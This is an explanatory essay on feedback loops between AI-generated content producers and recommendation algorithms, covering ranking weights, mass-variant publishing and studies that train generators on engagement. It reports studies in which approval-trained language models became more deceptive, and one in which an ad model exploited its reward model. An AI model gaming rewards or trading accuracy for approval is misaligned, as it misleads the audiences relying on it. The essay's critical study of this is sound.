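# How producers of AI-generated content and recommendation algorithms shape each other

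## How recommendation feeds work and why producers adapt to them

A recommender is the software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. On TikTok it selects almost everything in the main feed. On YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Spotify it works alongside subscriptions, searches and links from friends, but producers still depend on it heavily for new viewers and listeners. Producers notice what does well and make more of it. Some are now generative producers, meaning people, firms or software agents whose published content comes mostly from generative AI. The recommender also learns from how users respond to what producers publish, so the recommender and producers keep adapting to each other.

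In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three models for feeds. In a subscription model, users see posts from the accounts they follow. A network model adds whatever those accounts reshare. In an algorithmic model, the feed shows items that the software predicts a user will engage with, whoever posted them. Engagement means observable actions such as clicking, watching, liking, sharing and commenting. Real platforms mix the three models, but over two decades they have drifted toward the algorithmic one. A following takes years to build and gives a producer some protection. But when each item competes on its own predicted engagement, a newcomer can reach a million people with a first upload, and a change to the ranking algorithm can wipe out an established creator's audience.

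### One video's path through a feed

Suppose a woman uploads a forty-second video of herself restoring a rusty kitchen knife. The platform holds too many items to score every one for every user, so a fast, fairly crude first stage called candidate selection cuts the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand. Because nobody has watched the knife video yet, the software can match it to users only by its content, which includes the title, the description, the language and any features other models extract from the footage. As more people watch it, their behaviour becomes better evidence than the content, and the software treats two videos as similar if similar people engaged with them.

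A prediction model then estimates how likely a given user is to take actions such as liking the video, sharing it or watching it to the end, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. These estimates are poor for any one person. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The estimates are much better in aggregate, which is what matters for a platform's revenue.

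The recommender combines the predictions into a score, sorts the candidates and makes some corrections. X offers the most detailed public example. In August 2026 the company released its ranking code and settings, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of that code, describes the corrections. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% and a third about 44%, down to a floor of 25%. The software may also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place to give new material some exposure.

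Instagram explains in *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) that it first shows a reel (a short video) to a small group of non-followers whom it expects to enjoy it. It then shows the best-performing reels to a slightly wider group, and the best of those to a wider one still. A reel spreads if the first viewers watch it to the end and send it to friends, and mostly stops there if they swipe past. Watch time, retention, shares, likes and comments all serve here as ranking signals, meaning anything measured about a post or its audience that raises or lowers its place in the feed. Early responses matter so much that some people fake them using click farms and bots, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*.

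### The score

Most large platforms use some version of a weighted sum. For user u and item i:

score(u, i) = w₁ × P₁(u, i) + w₂ × P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(u, i)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user takes a particular action on this item, and each w is a weight that the platform's engineers set. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, get negative weights. Suppose the knife video competes for one slot against a post saying that anyone who puts a good knife in the dishwasher is an idiot. The numbers in this example are invented.

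| Predicted action | Weight | Knife video: probability | Knife video: contribution | Insult: probability | Insult: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Share | 20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| "Not interested" | −50 | 0.002 | −0.10 | 0.006 | −0.30 |
| **Score** | | | **0.50** | | **0.54** |

The insult ranks above the knife video because replies have a weight of 10, even though the user is less likely to like or share the insult and three times as likely to ask for less of the same. If the reply weight were 5, the knife video would score 0.45 and the insult 0.24.

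X's published settings have the same form, with about sixty predicted actions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, and the predicted probability of a report is normally tiny, so it is wrong to infer, as many people do, that one report cancels 468 likes. Nobody outside X can confirm that the live feed uses the published settings, but the general method is public. Twitter had already published an engagement formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so according to Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reports that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, disclosed its algorithm's principles in March 2025. According to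 the summary of Douyin's explanation in Cognitive Technology Team's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*, Douyin also multiplies the probability of each action by a value weight.

### Why the score is a proxy

Recommenders maximise a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what users or the platform value. A platform wants users to be glad they visited, or at least to return next month and view advertisements. No one can work out how much a single post contributes to that, but likes and finished videos arrive within seconds and for every post, so engineers use them as proxies.

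Ranking by a proxy can reward content the platform did not want to promote. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails became widespread. YouTube then switched to expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour friends and family over media and brands. But people comment on things that annoy them, and by 2019, Narayanan writes, divisive and outrage-provoking posts were gaining reach instead.

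The best recent evidence on how far engagement departs from users' stated values is a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, collected their feeds through a browser extension and compared the posts with their answers to a standard questionnaire on 19 values. Posts from accounts they followed matched those values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to run against them. The mismatch came mainly from replies rather than likes or reposts. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seem to have had an outsized effect on the ranking. The study is observational and its data are two years old. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since conceded that the algorithm's prediction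 of replies was the largest source of "ragebait" and said that a "15x boost" for friends' posts cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier offered no data, and the published code shows a smaller boost, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for some posts between users who follow each other.

Asking people what they want also produces a different feed. Participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose the values they wanted their feeds to favour, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement order. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should put first. Survey answers, like clicks, are only a proxy for what people prefer, partly because people like to describe themselves as readers of serious news. Still,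 a person who replies angrily to forty posts they would rather not have seen is poorly served, and a score based on replies does not measure this. YouTube now uses satisfaction surveys as well as behaviour.

### How attention becomes income

Producers care about the score because reaching an audience earns them money in several ways. YouTube shares advertising revenue with eligible channels. Advertisers pay more to reach Americans than most other people, which is why producers in much poorer countries make images for American audiences. Meta and TikTok have run bonus programmes that reward creators for views or engagement. Music services generally pool their revenue and divide it by share of streams, so a thousand dull tracks with a few plays each can earn as much as one good track with the same total, unless the service requires a minimum number of plays per track.

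Other producers sell things. On Douyin, according to *After visibility* (2025), sellers have to combine bought traffic with discounts and coupons because traffic alone does not produce sales. *'Traffic Rewards', 'Algorithmic Visibility', and 'Advertiser Satisfaction'* (2025), based partly on interviews with 19 full-time creators, describes how Douyin builds creators' desire for revenue in stages, through a repetitive and unequal exchange.

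Most of these routes pay for how much attention content gets, and hardly any depend on whether viewers were glad they watched. The platforms also give producers sensible advice on getting more attention, which in effect teaches them to adapt to the ranking. Instagram advises creators to post regularly, hook viewers in the first three seconds, check what share of them keep watching after that, and test reels on non-followers before releasing them to followers.

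Content farms adapted to search engines in a similar way long before generative AI. They looked up what people were typing into Google, commissioned cheap articles to match and sold advertising beside them. Demand Media, which owned the site eHow, was publishing about a million items a month in 2009, according to Wired. Some farms paid writers around $3.50 an article. Google changed its ranking in 2011 to push such sites down.

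Not every producer adapts this way. Juliane Lischka and Marcel Garz studied 37 established German news outlets over 54 months and found no increase in clickbait when Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking. On Facebook, interaction fell once clickbait exceeded about a fifth of an outlet's posts. Newspapers also have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous pages.

### What generative AI changes

The first change is a lower cost per item. At a hypothetical advertising rate of $5 per thousand views, an article that costs $3.50 to produce needs 700 views to break even, while one that costs two cents needs only four.

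Low production costs matter more because success is so uneven. Narayanan reports that an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times on YouTube. Nobody predicts the hits well, so a producer who can make videos cheaply will upload many of them, and can try twenty openings to the same video where a human crew would film one. X's ranking penalty for repeated authors limits this strategy within a single account, but presumably works less well against someone who runs fifty.

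Generative producers also work faster than content farms, which needed days to commission a batch of articles on a new subject. A generative producer can see that a format is becoming popular and publish variations within hours. Douyin says its recommender updates even faster, within minutes.

### The loop

All this makes a cycle with four steps:

1. Producers publish items, guided by what has earned attention so far.
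2. The recommender ranks the items and shows them to users.
3. Users watch, skip, like, reply or complain.
4. Both sides update: the recommender's models learn from those responses, and the producers study their own figures and their rivals' visible successes. Then the cycle starts again.

Two processes form a coupled system when each adapts to conditions that the other changes. De Pasquale and colleagues model users, the recommender and creators mathematically as such a system. A user's next state depends on their current state x and the recommended content y, so x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)). Similar equations describe the recommender and creators.

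Their small example contains no generated content but shows why the coupling between recommenders and producers matters. Two groups, each with 100 users, like a mainstream creator, and a group of 10 prefers a niche one. The recommender shows each user one item, always their favourite, which is the best ranking of the available items. The niche creator gets 10 of the 210 recommendations, under 5%. Creators in the model tend to quit below 10%, so this one quits, and the small group gets an item worth 0.2 to them instead of one worth 0.9. The recommender's predictions were correct, but its ranking changed which items were available.

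Spammers and email filters also adapt to each other, but when a junk message gets through and the recipient marks it as junk, the filter learns to block similar messages. A recommender instead learns to show more videos like a tuned one that people watch, and every other producer can see that the video worked.

### What people mean by "AI slop"

"AI slop" is the popular name for low-effort generated content made in volume. The programmer Simon Willison helped popularise "slop" in 2024, and Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society both made it their word of the year for 2025. The term is an insult, but people disagree about what it covers. Some apply it to any AI-generated picture, however good, while others mean only shoddy or unwanted AI content. Oliver Whang, in The New York Times, defined it economically, as content made to maximise the time people spend consuming it at the least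 cost. Cody Kommers and five co-authors argued in January 2026 that slop has no sharp boundary and proposed three typical marks: superficial competence, far less effort than it appears to have taken, and suitability for mass production. The curator Francesco D'Isa objects to the term because, he argues, most human culture was always slop and we remember the exceptions.

Much of the confusion comes from treating three properties as one: that AI made the item, that the item is poor, and that someone tuned it to the ranking. These often occur together, but not always. A 2009 eHow article could be poor and tuned to the ranking with no AI involved. A careful animator may use AI throughout and ignore the ranking. A skilled human YouTuber may test a dozen thumbnails to help an excellent film rank well. A rambling chatbot-written post about someone's holiday is AI-made and poor, but nobody tuned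 it to the ranking.

The evidence for each property also differs. Detection software can estimate whether a model made a video, and human raters can judge its quality, though they will disagree. Evidence of tuning comes from what the producer does over time, such as how many variants an account posts and which ones it repeats. Labeling AI content is a remedy for the first property only, whereas changing the ranking weights alters the reward for tuning, whether a person or a model made the item.

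## How producers tune generated content to ranking signals

Producers of AI-generated content tune it in three main ways. The simplest is to publish many items and make more of whichever spread. The second is to use AI to change only an item's title, thumbnail or description. The most demanding is to train the generating model on audience responses. Most of the evidence on mass publishing comes from journalists and people with something to sell, while researchers have tested the other two methods in large experiments.

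### Publishing many variants and keeping the winners

A producer using this method starts with a script or format and uses a video generator to make dozens or thousands of versions. The producer leaves the generator itself unchanged, watches which uploads get views or sales, makes more like those that do, and drops the rest.

Making many videos can pay even when the videos are bad. Suppose $1,000 buys either five human-made videos or 1,000 generated ones. If each video independently has a chance p of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit among n videos is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

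| | Human-made | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per video | $200 | $1 |
| Videos for $1,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each is a hit | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of hits | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one hit | 9.6% | 63% |

In this example, a generated video is twenty times less likely to succeed but two hundred times cheaper, so each dollar buys ten times as many expected hits. If its chance of success fell to 0.01%, the two strategies would produce about the same number of expected hits per dollar.

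The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that each video succeeds or fails independently, but versions of one dull idea will mostly fail together. If the generated videos came in ten batches of a hundred near-copies, and each batch succeeded or failed as a whole, the chance of any hit would drop to about 1%. The number of different ideas matters more than the number of videos, which is one reason these producers tend to start from something that has already worked for somebody else.

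The method also depends on free testing. Advertisers must pay to show each variant, but a platform shows each ordinary video to a small trial audience for free, as Instagram describes for reels. The producer doesn't need to judge what is good, because the recommender sorts the uploads.

404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* (2025) compares producers' trial and error with AI-generated videos to a hacker trying passwords until one works. Its main example is an AI-generated reel of a creature turning into a spider and then a giraffe in a shopping mall, which had 362 million views. The method is slightly more effective than the comparison suggests, because a producer can see that one video did somewhat better than another and build on it, while a hacker learns almost nothing about the right password from a wrong one.

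Some companies sell the whole process as a service. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (2025) reports that Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, offers to create and post content in bulk across thousands of social media accounts, which breaks the platforms' rules. The company runs its AI-generated TikTok accounts from a "phone farm", a bank of mobile phones. Its website promises "1 video, 100 ways" and, as 404 Media quotes it, "Winners get cloned, not repeated." The small differences between copies help the accounts avoid detection and bans. A co-founder said that one client got 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts. Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale* reports that a basic plan costs $1,500 a month and that a $7,500 plan allows up to 3,000 posts, or $2.50 a post for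 a customer who uses them all.

The best-documented operation sold food supplements through TikTok Shop, where video creators earn a commission when viewers buy the product. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* (2026) describes how Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, made a video for a brand called Rosabella. Chang copied the script from another account's video and changed it to present the remedy as an old one from Africa or Asia. He then used AI tools to generate two female presenters and a voice to read the script. The video got 1.3 million views, and Chang claimed to have earned $67,420 from it. He also advised matching the presenter to the buyer, for example by using a 50-year-old presenter for 50-year-old customers.

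A job advertisement linked to Rosabella asked for an editor who would make ten AI videos a day from preset scripts, and the brand's founder, Luca Washenko, said the brand had paid creators over $400,000 in a single month. Both men were addressing would-be creators, so they had reason to make the business sound lucrative. A competitor, Humann, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, in February 2026, alleging that Ambrosia coached creators to make misleading advertisements, many of them with fake doctors. Ambrosia denies this and argues in court filings that Humann has alleged no facts showing that it induced the creators' conduct.

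Producers who earn commissions select for persuasion as well as reach, because a video that holds attention but sells nothing earns them nothing. By July 2026 brands were doing this themselves, some by using AI to make several versions of a post that had done well and others by publishing hundreds of times a month, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop side hustlers are losing affiliate income to AI-generated influencer videos* (2026). TikTok supplies a tool for this purpose, AI Video Maker. However, EMARKETER's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop’s affiliate playbook* reports that at least one large brand, SharkNinja, refuses to pay commission on AI-generated videos of its products.

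All of these reports cover successes and include no data on the videos that nobody watched. The arithmetic above depends on the chance that a given generated video becomes a hit, and that chance remains unknown for real operations. People keep producing these videos, which suggests that some of them make money, but most could still be losing it.

### Optimising the packaging

Producers can generate a title in a few seconds and add it to an existing video. Viewers may read it, and it helps the recommender match a video to an audience before anyone has watched it.

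Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, tested AI-generated titles on an unnamed short-video platform, one of Asia's largest, with over 300 million daily users. The tool took several frames from an uploaded video, extracted any text in them and passed both to a language model. The platform had trained this model further on videos with well-matched titles, to produce titles that fitted the video rather than to maximise views.

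The platform randomly divided producers into two groups of about 1.02 million each. One group saw a suggested title on the posting page, which they could accept, edit or delete. The other had to write their own title or leave the box empty. These producers posted 10.7 million videos between 8 and 21 August 2023, and the researchers counted each video's views over its first two weeks. Viewers saw titles only in small type at the bottom of the screen, with no sign of whether AI had written them. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the effects mainly to the recommender rather than to the titles' appeal to viewers.

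Access to the tool raised "valid watches" by 1.6% and total watch time by 0.9%. A valid watch lasts at least seven seconds, or the whole video if it is shorter. These averages include many producers who ignored the suggested title, and technical faults kept over two million titled videos in the treatment group from receiving one. For videos whose producers adopted the suggested title word for word, the estimated gains were 7.1% in valid watches and 4.1% in watch time.

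The larger figures come from a standard correction. Producers in the treatment group used the suggested title unchanged on roughly 23% of their videos, and dividing the 1.6% effect by 0.23 gives about 7%. This assumes that the offer had no effect on producers who didn't use the title verbatim. The 1.6% figure is more reliable because that assumption is doubtful: many producers rewrote the suggestion, and some users said in a survey that it gave them ideas.

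Most of the gain came from adding titles and hashtags to videos that would otherwise have had none. Without the tool, 59% of videos had a title and 34% had hashtags. With it, those shares rose to about 83% and 59%. The recommender then predicted viewers' behaviour more accurately. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case where the viewer took an action, such as liking the video, above a random case where the viewer did not. AUC rose from 0.892 to 0.921 for likes and from 0.823 to 0.848 for shares.

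With AI titles, entertainment videos such as personal vlogs gained 1.8% in valid watches, while "utilitarian" videos (news and how-to) lost 1.4%. Producers with fewer than 420 followers, whom the study classes as less skilled, gained about 2%, while the rest gained 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to what the AI titles replaced. Vloggers and small producers had often left the title blank, so almost any title helped, whereas people posting news or instructions had usually written a detailed one.

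This is probably right, but missing titles can't be the whole explanation. Before the experiment, 57.3% of entertainment videos and 61.3% of utilitarian ones had titles, and a four-point gap is too small to turn a gain into a loss. The quality of the existing titles must have differed too. Someone who films a knife restoration as a lesson might write "removing rust from a carbon-steel blade with vinegar". A model given a few frames might generate "amazing knife restoration", which gives the recommender much less to match on.

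Another comparison in the study supports this reading, though it is less reliable. Among videos that had titles, those in the treatment group got 37.9% fewer valid watches than similar ones in the control group. The tool changed which videos had titles, so randomisation does not protect this comparison, and the researchers had to match videos on their observable features and assume that nothing else differed. Videos whose producers kept less than 20% of the suggested wording did 16.5% better than matched controls, but people who rewrite titles may also make better videos.

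The experiment can't show how much the platform as a whole would gain. Viewers have limited time, so the treatment group may have drawn some of its extra watches from other producers, including those in the control group. If everyone had good titles, the advantage would partly cancel out, though better matching might still lead people to watch more.

Advertising systems go further and choose how to present a product based on the predicted response. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a model that picks among images for the same advertisement on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In month-long tests, it raised the click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) by 2.4% when its choices went straight to users, and by 1.32% when a second system ranked the images again before display. *Interactor* (2026) describes a search advertising system in which a single advertisement can have thousands of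 possible combinations of title, description and image, and software picks one for each person. Two people searching for the same thing may therefore see different advertisements for the same product.

### Training the generator on audience response

Mass publishing and better packaging leave the generator unchanged. Producers can also use past audience responses to adjust the model's parameters, so that its next attempt starts closer to what scores well, even without a prompt asking for that. This requires a record of which texts or images did well, a training method that makes similar output more likely, and a way to stop training before the output turns to nonsense.

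In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training also makes a model less honest. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics products, campaign speeches from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and 1,024 others for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

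For every source text, the model wrote two competing messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 from short character descriptions. Each audience member read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. Some of the simulated voters and shoppers were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discard the losing message and train the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

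L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

Here, a is the source text, m_y is the message that most of the audience preferred, and π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that a model with settings θ writes that message. E is the average over the training examples. Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to write the preferred messages. Accuracy affects the loss only if the audience prefers accurate messages.

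The second method, text feedback, adds the audience's comments:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[Σᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Each tᵢ is one audience member's written thoughts about the two messages, and the sum runs over all 20 people. The model must now also predict each person's comments, which may include details missing from the votes, such as which phrase put someone off. The weight λ, which El and Zou set to 1, controls how much this second task counts. Each training run took an hour or two on a single processor, so a small marketing firm could afford to do the same.

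The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new source texts. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after rejection fine-tuning | Win rate after text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% |
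| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The gains are modest, and Qwen hardly improved at selling. El and Zou looked for harm by having a stronger model, GPT-4o, check each message against a fixed question. The percentages below are the shares of messages GPT-4o flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
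| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Populism (elections) | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
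| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The largest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation almost tripled from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's posts, by contrast, won more often after training, and their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

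The disinformation check covered only numbers or quantitative claims in the message that were missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80. That is a bad error in news, but most people use "disinformation" for something more deliberate. The misrepresentation check caught cases such as the model describing a watch cover as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. When people rechecked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts, they mostly agreed with them, but found that GPT-4o had missed a good deal of unsafe encouragement.

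The figures in the paper's abstract make the gains and harms look more closely linked than they were. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama showed the gain after rejection fine-tuning and the rise after text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in relative terms, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism. The social media figures do come from a single model and method.

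Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since disinformation rates can evidently differ by a percentage point or two without any training. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, which GPT-4o-mini simulated from demographic details such as age and income. Neither audience could have affected the models before training, so their initial rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But Qwen's rate before training was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%.

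Even so, misrepresentation and populism rose for both models, with both training methods and with both audiences, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The other harms were weaker with the demographic audience. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

It is less clear that competition for approval caused the harm. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by half after rejection fine-tuning, even though its sales pitches won no more often. Training a model on its own output might make it less accurate regardless of what the audience prefers. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help settle this, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with models that had not been fine-tuned.

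In a test of whether real people shared the simulated audience's taste, 38 people compared sales text for 49 products from the untrained Llama and from the version trained on feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), and the simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train on simulated customers, but the reported statistical significance is overstated because it treats 925 answers from 38 people as independent. The test also covered only the sales task and involved no actual purchases.

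Unlike in a real feed, only two messages competed at a time in this setting, and no recommender decided who saw them. The simulated readers saw the messages without the source, so they could not catch an invented number, and a producer who misled them lost no followers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication. But real users often can't check a claim either, and a recommender that counts replies could promote a false claim because people argue with it.

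Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a model on 400,000 comments from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. The model learned to predict which comments would score well relative to the comment they answered, and it was right about 71% of the time. They then used its predictions as a reward for training six other language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and the higher-scoring ones become more likely.

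When Scott and Roberts trained six models on ordinary chat conversations with the Reddit-based reward, toxicity fell in five of them. But all six scored worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. General knowledge barely changed, so the lower scores were not simply due to lost knowledge. Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves favour something other than accuracy.

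Their evidence for this is mixed. When they trained directly on Reddit conversations, truthfulness fell in three models and rose in the other three, although they describe the decline as consistent. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters. Still, the main result is plausible to anyone who has seen confident wrong answers get upvoted, and it suggests that checking tuned content only for abuse would miss part of the problem.

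### Facebook advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has run the best-documented live test of a generator trained on clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests alternative wordings when an advertiser enters ad text. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and Facebook then shows the versions that perform best.

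The researchers started from past cases in which an advertiser had run several human-written texts with the same image and the same target audience. Because only the words differed, they could credit any difference in clicks to the words. This gave them about seven million pairs, each with a better and a worse text, and they trained a reward model to tell which was which. For an original text x and two versions y₁ and y₂, the probability that y₁ does better is

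P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

where r is the score that the reward model gives each version. If the scores are equal the probability is 50%, and it rises toward 100% as y₁ pulls ahead.

The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before. That is only slightly better than chance, but a small edge is useful when a system writes hundreds of thousands of advertisements.

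Reinforcement learning then pushed the generator toward high-scoring text:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) − α length(y)]

The KL term measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original one, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The last term penalises long text, because the model otherwise tended to write more. Even with these restraints, the reward score kept rising after irrelevant or repetitive passages had started to make the writing worse, because the model had begun to exploit mistakes in the reward model. The team therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model and some human judgements.

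The live test ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave half of them AdLlama and the other half a model trained to imitate good examples, without click data. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The result is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.03).

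This result does not show that AI outperforms human writers, because both groups had an AI model. Part of the gain may also come from having more variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8, while the number of advertisements stayed the same. This gave Facebook's delivery system more variations to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, call click-through a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They report no test of whether the new text was more misleading. A model trained on clicks could have learned to describe products more clearly or to exaggerate, and the published results are consistent with either. Given El and Zou's findings, this seems a strange omission, particularly for a company that can run experiments on tens of thousands of advertisers.

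Other advertising systems use similar training. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) trains explicitly for click-through and counts a generated text as good if it beats the human-written one in live testing. The model in *Interactor*, which writes advertisement descriptions, was also trained by reinforcement learning. In a test across more than 140,000 advertisers and 60 million displays, it raised advertising revenue by 0.74%, and the system has handled most of the platform's traffic since late May 2026. The share of descriptions that human raters gave the top grade also rose by seven percentage points. So this kind of tuning need not make content worse, at least when the operator checks quality before release.

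### Combining training with live tests

A newer system at Meta combines the publish-and-select method with a model trained on past responses. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, trained a small model on earlier randomised tests to rank marketing texts. An ordinary language model wrote five versions of a human-written text, the small model ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write five more. After many such runs and a human review, the best candidates went into a live test.

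The main test compared 40 AI-written versions of a promotional email with 10 human-written ones, across 5.1 million recipients in three batches. The first batch was split equally among the versions, and in later batches, more people received the versions that seemed most likely to be the best. The top AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the top human one, and the top six versions were all AI-written. In two smaller tests, of a push notification and another email, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

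These effects are much larger than AdLlama's 6.7%, but they measure something different. Lee and colleagues compare the best of 40 attempts with the best of 10, and the side with more attempts would tend to win even if both wrote equally well. Only 22 of all 50 versions beat the human average. Typical AI versions were unremarkable, and the advantage came from a few outliers, as in the invented example of the thousand videos.

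The ranking model could not identify those outliers by itself. The version it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and none of the AI versions in its top ten beat the best human email. Five of the six that did were in its top 30. More rounds of rewriting did not help either. In a separate check, a second ranking model not used in the rewriting scored the text clearly higher after one round, but the improvement was smaller after two or three. The system works because the ranking model improves the batch and real recipients' responses then determine which email is best. Lee and colleagues measured opens and other engagement, but do not report whether recipients bought more.

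Who can work this way depends largely on access to data. Meta had seven million comparisons from its own advertisers, and Lee and colleagues needed a history of randomised tests. A person running fifteen TikTok accounts sees only the figures for their own uploads and rivals' public view counts. Doublespeed advertises that its best-performing content becomes training data for the next batch, but publishes no test of how well this works. For most independent producers, posting a lot and copying successful posts is a crude substitute for training on clicks. Advertisers on Facebook can instead accept a suggestion from a model that Meta has already trained on other advertisers' results.

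## How recommenders learn from generated content

Producers study how people respond to their content, and the recommender trains on the same responses. But only recommended items get any response, as Stoecker, Bayer and Weber point out in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025). If the knife-restoration video reaches 300 people in its first hour, the recommender has 300 pieces of evidence about who likes it, while a better video that reached nobody has produced none. The next version of the recommender trains on these records, and its recommendations determine which records the version after it will train on.

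Researchers knew about this loop well before generative AI, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) noted that it can reinforce itself. In the simulations in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), recommendation lists concentrated on popular items over time and covered less of the catalogue. The system's record of each user's taste also drifted, though the tastes themselves had not necessarily changed. For example, someone who watches generated cat videos because the feed is full of them will appear in the data to prefer them.

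### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose generated items start with 10% of impressions (an impression is one showing of one item to one user) and earn 1.1 times as much engagement per impression as other content. Each round, the recommender divides impressions in proportion to the engagement that each kind of content earned in the round before. After n rounds, the ratio of generated to other impressions is

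r(n) = (10/90) × 1.1ⁿ

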